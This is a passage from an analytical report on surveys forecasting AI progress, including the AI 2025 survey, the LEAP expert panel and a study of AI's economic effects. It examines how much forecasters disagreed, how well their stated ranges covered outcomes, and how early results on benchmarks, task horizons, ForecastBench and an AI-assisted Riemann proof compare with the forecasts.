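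This correlation does not show that disagreement makes a consensus more accurate. The gap and the error both depend on the survey's median, which was accurate on FrontierMath partly by luck. If we measure the error from the midpoint between the two groups, as with the tournament's climate and computing questions, the correlation weakens to −0.54. If the gap and the error were unrelated, six pairs of numbers would still give a correlation at least that far from zero about 30% of the time. The Metaculus forecasters also answered later than most of the survey's respondents, so some of the gaps reflect newer information.

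Even a complete ranking of all seven questions could not show whether the spread measures real uncertainty. With seven questions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example, where the spread always matched the true uncertainty, its ordinary correlation with the error was only about 0.39. A test on seven questions would therefore usually fail to detect a good measure of uncertainty, so a non-significant result could not rule one out.

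A few questions can still provide a counterexample, and revenue is a clear one. The two medians differed by 2%, and both were only a little over half of the actual figure. Cotra's forecast was similar, at about $17 billion. These forecasts were not independent, because many people extrapolated the same past growth and probably started from the same outdated figure. By contrast, *AI 2027*, with a few more months of information, forecast about $18 billion for OpenAI alone, close to the company's actual revenue of roughly $20 billion.

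Other small groups on Metaculus answered some of the same questions, and the ranges from their pooled forecasts include stated uncertainty as well as disagreement. In February 2025, ten people answered the SWE-bench question for a Harvard student group on AI safety. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025) gives a median of 94.2%, with the middle half of the pooled forecast between 90.5% and 96.9%. The actual score was almost ten points below the bottom of that range. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so people who all expect a high score cannot disagree by much, even if they are wrong.

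Nine forecasters gave a much wider range for revenue in the same week. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) gives a median of $18.2 billion, a middle half from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion, and a 4.7% chance of more than $40 billion. The outcome was still outside the middle half, but the group had given it a reasonable chance. Someone who saw only the medians of several groups would have thought the revenue forecast much more certain than this group did.

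### How often the stated ranges were right

Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question also gave a usable 80% interval. Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | People who answered | Valid intervals | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
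| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 317 | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 317 | 111 | 57.7% |

About 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The OSWorld figure is probably a little too high, because Epoch AI seems to have calculated it before the correction from 66.3% to 72.6%.

But the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, and for judging whether the ranges were wide enough, all the intervals on one question are worth roughly one observation. Suppose everyone gives a range of 20 points on either side of their central forecast, and the central forecasts follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the outcome is 50, about 95% of the intervals will contain it. If it is 70, only half will, and if it is 80, only 16% will. The forecasters and their ranges are the same in all three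 cases. Asking ten thousand more people would give a more precise percentage, but it wouldn't show whether an outcome of 80 was bad luck or something the forecasters should have expected.

Treating each question as one observation gives an average coverage of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 87%. This interval is still too narrow, because the five benchmark scores depend on many of the same models. The results are consistent with forecasters being either well calibrated or moderately overconfident. The people who gave intervals may also have thought harder than the majority who didn't.

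We can also use coverage to roughly compare disagreement with stated uncertainty on the two questions where the consensus forecast nearly matched the outcome. If the two are equal, a respondent's interval can miss only when it is too narrow to reach from their central forecast to the consensus. On RE-Bench, 13% of the intervals missed. If central forecasts follow a bell curve and everyone's range has the same width, this implies that disagreement made up about 42% of the pooled variance. On FrontierMath, where 24% missed, the share is about 54%. We would expect this difference if o3 had split the respondents into two groups. These estimates are crude because people's ranges surely differed in width.

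The revenue intervals did worst, but they were still a better guide to uncertainty than the agreement between the medians. About 64 of the 111 intervals contained $30.4 billion, so more than half of the people who gave a range had allowed for revenue nearly twice the consensus.

### Early and late timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Binksmith and colleagues also find that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated. As with the tournament's risk forecasts, this suggests that some of the disagreement came from consistent views rather than noise. However, the o3 announcement could have contributed to the correlations, because people who answered after it would have been more optimistic about several benchmarks at once.

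Neither the group with early timelines nor the group with late timelines made clearly better forecasts. On the five benchmarks, the early group scored −0.014 on average and the late group scored 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups had been equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time. Higher forecasts scored better on Cybench, where progress was faster than the consensus forecast, and worse on SWE-bench, where it was slower.

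The benchmark results give no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date for human-level AI, because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project writes that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and that the benchmark forecasts were about right, which taken naively suggests that AI is approximately on track for 2030. Epoch AI explains that people can agree on benchmarks and still disagree about timelines, because someone may expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean AI can do most real work.

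### The 2026 survey

The organisers ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of the people developing it. The forecasts are for the end of 2026, so the main results should be available in early 2027.

After a large miss, Cotra gave a wide range for the three companies' annualised revenue as of 31 December 2026. The median is $110 billion, and the 80th percentile, $300 billion, is five times the 20th, $60 billion. By contrast, for the February 2025 group on Metaculus, the top of the middle half was less than twice the bottom.

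Revenue may again have grown faster than the central forecast. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion in annualised revenue for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to hold most of the market for the most advanced models. The final figure will also depend on accounting, because when customers buy access through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price.

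## The LEAP panel: how much of the variation is disagreement

The AI 2025 survey allowed only a rough comparison of disagreement with stated uncertainty. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a direct one because it collects central forecasts and ranges from the same people on the same questions.

### The panel

Murphy and colleagues report on the first three monthly surveys, or waves. In these, 339 experts gave complete forecasts at least once: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, compared with 16 minutes for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

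The people who answered differed somewhat from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for such differences, but the weighting hardly changes the results.

For most numerical questions, each person gives their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, and its scoring rule rewards people for reporting the percentiles they actually believe. For the 25th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large when a forecast is too high as when it is too low, so people do best by naming a value they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can still tempt people to give extreme forecasts, which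 would add to the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to repeat some LEAP questions every year. It first did this in spring 2026, with a question from the first wave. Repeated answers from the same people could eventually help separate stable views from noise.

### From three numbers to a split

Three percentiles don't determine a variance, so Murphy and colleagues first fit a curve to each person's numbers. They use a beta distribution for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with one limit, such as investment, which can't fall below zero. They choose the curve whose 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are closest to the person's answers. The match is generally not exact, as with the gamma curves in AI Impacts' surveys.

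The pooled forecast is the weighted average of all these curves. By the law of total variance, its variance is the sum of the average variance within each person's curve and the variance between people's means. Across all questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance was within people's curves and 51% was between people.

If disagreement makes up 51% of the variance, the standard deviation of the central forecasts is about 71% of the pooled standard deviation, because the square root of 0.51 is about 0.71. Someone who saw only the central forecasts would underestimate the panel's total uncertainty by about 29%.

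### Work hours assisted by AI

One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. In the table, the typical personal range runs from the median of the panelists' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles.

| End of year | Median forecast | Middle half of central forecasts | Typical personal range | Pooled standard deviation | Variance within persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
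| 2025 | 4% | 3–5.1% | 2.5–6% | 5.7 points | 65% |
| 2027 | 8% | 5–15% | 5–14% | 13 points | – |
| 2030 | 18% | 9–30% | 9–28% | 22 points | 53% |

For 2030, the two ranges are nearly the same, which fits a split of the variation into 53% within people and 47% between them. The middle half of the pooled forecast runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is wider than either range.

The pooled standard deviation almost quadrupled between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts. The reported shares imply that the within-person standard deviation grew from about 4.6 to 16 points, and the between-person standard deviation, which measures disagreement, from about 3.4 to 15 points. Disagreement may have grown faster because differences over growth rates compound. If two people start from 4% and expect yearly growth of 30% and 60%, their forecasts are only 1.2 points apart after one year but 27 points apart after five.

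This pattern doesn't hold for every question. Disagreement made up 59% of the variance in forecasts of AI-discovered drugs' share of sales in 2027, but 52% for 2040. It made up 47% of the variance in forecasts of self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips for both 2027 and 2030.

Some of the disagreement about work hours may come from the question's wording. One expert asked whether a brief that would have taken five hours, but takes 30 minutes with AI, counts as 30 minutes of assisted work or five hours. Murphy and colleagues dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

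The work-hours question, like two questions in the AI 2025 survey, gave respondents an outdated starting figure. They saw an estimate of 2% for late 2024, but a newer version of the study behind that estimate gives about 4.1%, already slightly above the panel's median forecast for the end of 2025. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes a quarterly survey of workers that now tracks this figure.

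### Why the public's split is different

Disagreement between people made up 63% of the variance in the public's forecasts, and only 37% came from each person's own uncertainty. One reason is that the public gave narrower ranges than experts did. For work hours in 2030, their typical range was 6.1% to 14%, about 8 points wide, while the experts' was 19 points wide. The middle half of the public's central forecasts spanned 18 points, close to the experts' 21. The high share of disagreement on this question therefore seems to come mainly from the public's greater confidence, although they presumably knew less about the subject.

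Forecasts of self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 suggest another reason:

| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of central forecasts | Typical personal range | Variance between persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10–40% | 8–35% | 47% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 3–25% | 4–20% | 48% |
| Public | 12% | 5–29% | 5–20% | 66% |

The superforecasters and the public have similar ranges in both middle columns, but disagreement makes up 48% of the variance for one group and 66% for the other. Most of that gap must come from answers outside the middle half. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so a few people with extreme forecasts can change disagreement's share even if typical members of the two groups disagree equally.

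### How far to trust the split

The result also depends on the shape of the fitted curves. LEAP doesn't ask for percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th, so half of each person's probability is filled in by the curve. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable in those tails. Suppose everyone's quartiles are 10 points either side of their median, and the variance between people is 220. The table shows three curves that fit those answers exactly.

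| Assumed curve | Variance within each person | Disagreement's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no tails | 133 | 62% |
| Bell curve | 220 | 50% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 513 | 30% |

Disagreement's share of the variation ranges from 30% to 62% for the same answers. The beta and gamma curves are sensible choices for LEAP's questions, but this range means the result of 49% to 51% is less precise than it looks.

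Extreme forecasts seem to matter most for the short-term forecast of work hours. The middle half of the central forecasts for 2025 runs from 3% to 5.1%. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, that range would imply a standard deviation of 1.6 points, but the reported split implies about 3.4. A small number of very high forecasts probably explains much of this apparent disagreement. For 2030, the two estimates of the standard deviation are almost equal, at 15.6 and 15.1 points.

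Pooling creates a different problem. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two unrelated quantities, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster knows the first quantity and the other knows the second. Each centers their forecast on the number they know, with a standard deviation of 10 for the one they don't, so both are perfectly calibrated.

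The average of their forecasts is half the true sum, so its error has a variance of 50. The pooled forecast has an average variance of 150, of which 100 comes from the spread within each forecaster's distribution and 50 from the difference between the forecasters. Its 80% intervals would contain the outcome about 96% of the time. Pooling adds uncertainty when the forecasters have different information, even though combining that information makes the average more accurate.

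If forecasters are overconfident, the width that disagreement adds to a pooled forecast may help correct for it. The pooled bands for American inflation had about the right coverage, while those based on the median forecaster's own range were too narrow. But Hypermind's first pooled forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too narrow even with disagreement included. We can't tell which case LEAP resembles until enough of its questions resolve.

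The roughly equal split provides no evidence either way, because it is a ratio. If every expert's range were half as wide and every central forecast were half as far from the panel's average, the pooled standard deviation for work hours in 2030 would be 11 points instead of 22, but the split would still be 53% to 47%.

### What fails to explain the disagreement

The LEAP panel gives little clear evidence that experts' forecasts differ by profession, though people often think of economists as sceptical about AI and company staff as optimistic. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts in pairs on 68 forecasts that clearly measure AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The small excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons are related. The same people gave all three percentiles, often for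 several dates, so one unusual group could produce several significant results. The groups are also too small to rule out modest differences.

The groups' medians are close, even though about half of the pooled variance comes from disagreement between individuals. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, agreement between groups is weak evidence that their shared forecast is right.

Past accuracy explains little of the disagreement among the public. Its correlation with people's forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27 across questions.

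The experts' written reasons suggest that some of them interpret the same evidence differently. One wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another described the last three years of progress as "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could lead to highly autonomous systems.

### The pace of AI or its consequences

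People may also disagree about the economy because they expect different progress in AI or different consequences from the same progress. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these causes in their 2026 paper on AI's economic effects. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

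Respondents gave probabilities that AI progress by 2030 would best match a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On selected questions, respondents then gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles twice, once for their overall forecast and once assuming rapid progress.

A person's overall forecast is a mixture of what they expect with rapid progress and what they expect without it. Karger and colleagues therefore calculated the mean and variance of each person's forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They excluded forecasts for which this gave a negative variance, which is impossible. On some questions, this removed up to about a fifth of the economists' forecasts.

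They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of economic growth in 2030:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Each forecaster's standard deviation is 0.9 points with rapid progress and 0.6 without it. Their overall means differ by 1.6 points. If both gave rapid progress a 25% chance, the means would be 3.5% and 3.3%, so almost all of this gap comes from how likely they think rapid progress is.

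The variance of their pooled forecast has four parts. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 78%, and the forecasters' different probabilities for rapid progress contribute 11%. Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario contributes 8%, and their different growth forecasts for the same scenario contribute the last 3%. In this example, disagreement about AI's pace contributes more than three times as much to the variance as disagreement about its consequences.

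The economists' real forecasts show the opposite. The first column of the next table combines both kinds of within-person uncertainty. Labour force participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, and wealth inequality is the share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households.

| Economists' forecast | Uncertainty within persons | Disagreement about consequences | Disagreement about AI's pace |
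|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The economists did disagree about AI, with the middle half of their probabilities for rapid progress ranging from 6.7% to 20%, but these differences had little effect on their economic forecasts.

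A formula shows why. Let $p_i$ be person $i$'s probability of rapid progress, and let $g_R$ and $g_S$ be the panel's mean growth forecasts with and without it. The variance due to disagreement about pace is

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)\,(g_R-g_S)^2 .$$

The economists' probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, and the reported shares imply that they expected rapid progress to add about one point to growth in 2030. Their disagreement about pace therefore moved expected growth by only about 0.1 points, compared with a pooled standard deviation of 1.5 points. If they had expected rapid progress to add 5.4 points, as in the two-forecaster example, the same disagreement would have moved expected growth by about half a point.

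So the small share for AI's pace depends on most of the economists' belief that even rapid progress would raise growth only modestly. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. If so, they could share a large error that wouldn't show up in the decomposition.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios could also hide disagreement about pace. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for slow progress ranged from 16.8% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 were close, at 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. A rough calculation with the same formula suggests that separating these scenarios would raise the share for pace from 0.3% to about 2%, still well below the share for consequences.

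A harder problem is that people may have pictured different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario covered both mental work and robotics, and someone could expect much faster progress in one than in the other. The method would count these differences in interpretation as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

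LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results also support that conclusion. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. The surveys had different participants and dates, so this is only a rough comparison.

Disagreement made up a smaller share of the variance here than in LEAP's first three waves. GDP growth has a long and fairly stable history that gives everyone a similar starting point, while AI's share of work hours was close to zero a few years ago. The middle half of the economists' central growth forecasts for 2030 ranged only from 2.0% to 3.0%. If the forecasts were normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of 0.7 points, half the pooled figure.

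Disagreement was larger for distant and less familiar outcomes. Among AI experts, different views about consequences made up 62% of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, compared with 40% among economists.

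## The LEAP panel: the first outcomes

Most of LEAP's deadlines fall at the end of 2026 or later, but events have already settled a few questions or come close.

| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Public's median | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| Longest software task done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | at least 3.1 hours, probably much more |
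| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | about equal in July 2026, disputed |
| Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% | – | proof in November 2026, official recognition pending |

The table over-represents fast progress, as the dated milestones from the 2016 survey do, because a question about a record or a first achievement can be settled early only if AI does well. The four rows therefore can't show that the panel is too cautious in general, but they can show how large some of its errors are.

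### Programming problems and long tasks

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert expected. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This commentary seems to be the closest the institute has come to publishing an accuracy report for LEAP.

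Forecasters disagreed about this benchmark. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, which would be much faster progress than the median expert expected.

The outcome is also less precise than it looks. A reader of the institute's article points out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each. On a test that small, a model with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62% could plausibly score 33%. Because the outcome is the highest score by any model, luck also tends to push it up.

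On FrontierMath, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by 2030, and that 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The median forecast implies a rise of only 34 points over the next five years, although the score rose by almost 39 points in 2025 alone. The forecast may still be right, since the last problems on a benchmark are often the hardest.

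The question about long tasks uses a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

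When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Many respondents had probably already based their answers on the old record, which was about half the new figure.

The experts' median of 3.4 hours implies a doubling of the horizon about every seven months, close to its average pace from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the May figure would grow to about 6.6 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, which would bring it to about 14 hours. Unless progress nearly stopped in May, the median will be too low, probably by a factor of two to four.

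Progress seems to have continued. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest tasks. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks, but judged the advance roughly in line with the trend.

The three groups' medians for the end of 2026 differed by a factor of less than 1.2, so the spread between them did not indicate an error this large. The groups disagreed more about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even at the slower pace, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

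The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, and then to take at least three years to slightly more than double again. They may have foreseen a sharp slowdown, or may not have connected the two questions. As with the Putnam contest in the 2016 survey, the amount of disagreement depended on whether people forecast a date or a value at a fixed date.

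One forecaster's range shows another difficulty. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the end-of-year time horizon at 50% success, METR's other standard measure. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, Faisal reported that the newest models could finish tasks about a work week long. If that refers to 50% success, the result is near the top of Cotra's range.

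But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, while the top of Cotra's forecast range was less than three times the bottom. METR has few very long tasks, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When the measurement is this noisy, a forecast can miss the published figure and still be right about the model. The 80% horizon should be less affected by this noise so far, because it depends on shorter tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the November update, which includes a larger set of tasks.

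### The Riemann hypothesis

In summer 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. For 2030, the median expert gave about 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50%. For 2040, the median was 60%, and the middle half ran from 30% to 81%.

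On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

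The proof came early relative to the panel's forecasts. If the median expert's 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance of a proof by late November 2026 was about 5%. If the expert also allowed two years for official recognition, the chance was about 8%.

According to Murphy and colleagues, a proof makes the answer "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI, or people who testify to substantial help from AI, have found a solution. The help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

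These criteria can be read in at least two ways. The institute might only have to state clearly that the problem has been solved, or it might have to accept the solution under its prize rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, who took the second view. The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore put the chance at only 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

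The Clay Mathematics Institute discussed the announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) summarises the institute's position that a computer check does not meet the prize rules by itself, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Under those rules, a paper would have to appear by the end of 2028 for the question to resolve as "yes" by the 2030 deadline. Even that might be too late, since the institute took about seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier.

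So the panel's score depends heavily on procedure. The median forecast has a squared error of 0.63 if the 2030 question resolves as "yes", but only 0.04 if recognition comes in 2031, even though AI will have done the same mathematics on the same day in both cases.

The spread of answers also mixes different kinds of disagreement. One expert may have said 10% because they doubted AI could do the mathematics, and another because they expected the institute to be slow. Mayland suspects the question's detailed terms lowered many forecasts. He also thinks some people hadn't seen a statement from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That statement influenced Mayland's own forecast most.

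Measured in odds, disagreement was about equally large for both deadlines, with the upper quartile's odds 9 times the lower quartile's for 2030 and 10 times for 2040. But if both questions resolve as "yes", the median's squared error will be four times as large for 2030 as for 2040. A single proof isn't enough to test the panel's probabilities, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. It does show that similar disagreement can go with very different errors.

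### ForecastBench and the meaning of parity

ForecastBench, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems forecast real events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human benchmark comes from superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, respondents forecast when AI would beat that benchmark. The medians ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2033 for the public. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions. In May, AI systems had already matched them on the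 data questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak standard. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data do not rule out equality, but they may not rule out a sizeable difference either. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the benchmark in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The AI systems answer different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute also tests many systems, and one may eventually come out ahead by chance. After the July announcement, the company replied that it was unfair to compare systems that keep improving with a fixed set of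 human forecasts from 2024.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the market questions. Forecasters see the market price before they answer, so anyone can do fairly well by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0173 lower than that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and Cassi's system's error was 0.0220 lower. Dominus also found that the different mix of questions hardly affected the superforecasters' score, which answers part of Good Judgment's objection.

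However, the human result depends on only 57 resolved market questions. If we combine the two confidence intervals that Dominus gives, the true difference could be anything from a lead of about 0.020 for the superforecasters to a lead of about 0.029 for Cassi's system. Either lead would be larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market. The July result therefore shows that the best AI system is competitive with the 2024 superforecasters, but not that it has beaten them.

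The dispute matters less for judging the panel's errors. If the July result counts, the experts' median forecast was about four years too late and the superforecasters' was about two years too late. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. If AI clearly wins that comparison, the milestone will still have come well before the experts' median of 2030, and probably before the superforecasters' median of 2028.

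Respondents also disagree about what the milestone would mean, and the dates don't show this. According to Good Judgment, many respondents who gave early dates argued that the benchmark's design made an AI win easier. Someone who thinks AI will soon have excellent judgment and someone who thinks the test is lenient can both answer 2028, so the spread between them would be zero even though they disagree about AI.

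### How the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026, LEAP again asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents divided their probability among levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

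| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters converged, with the gap between them falling from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

Some evidence suggests that the spread among experts narrowed as the average rose. The share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. But this counts only each person's most likely level, and the other 47% could have become more scattered. The published averages don't include a standard deviation, which would show whether the overall spread narrowed.

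Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels, more than four times the rise in the experts' average. Everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news, so either they interpreted it in opposite ways or many of their answers were unstable.

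These repeated answers give a rough upper limit on the noise. If nobody had really changed their mind, independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels in each answer would produce changes of that size. If some people did change their minds, the noise was smaller.

We can't tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate. The institute will never score this question, because it considers the answer inherently subjective.

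### Questions that the panel will settle

For some other subjective questions, the institute plans to use the panel's later opinion as the outcome. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The first version of the LEAP report presented the 23% as the probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out that this was a mistake, because experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then corrected both its report and that announcement.

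Two forecasters with different expectations about AI progress should sometimes give the same answer, such as 23%. One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Two forecasters can also expect the same technology and give different answers because they disagree about how their colleagues will describe it.

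The spring 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake, because agreement among more than half of the panelists is a definite event with a probability. The outcome is still an opinion and depends on who is on the panel at the time. If the membership changes much, the institute plans to recruit or reweight experts to keep the mix similar, but this can't correct for a change in what people mean by "AGI".

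Having a large panel settle questions is defensible. No instrument measures whether AI progress has been "rapid", and relying on an outside authority can bring its own complications, as the Millennium Prize question shows. A panel at least gives an answer on a known date.

But panel votes can't reveal an error the panel still shares when it votes. Suppose most panelists in 2030 judge progress by the products they use and overlook more capable systems inside AI companies. They would vote for moderate progress, and forecasters who predicted that vote would score well. Even if the panel's opinion about AI was wrong, the consensus error would be small because the panel had correctly predicted that opinion.

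## Comparing the cases: when a wide spread went with a large error

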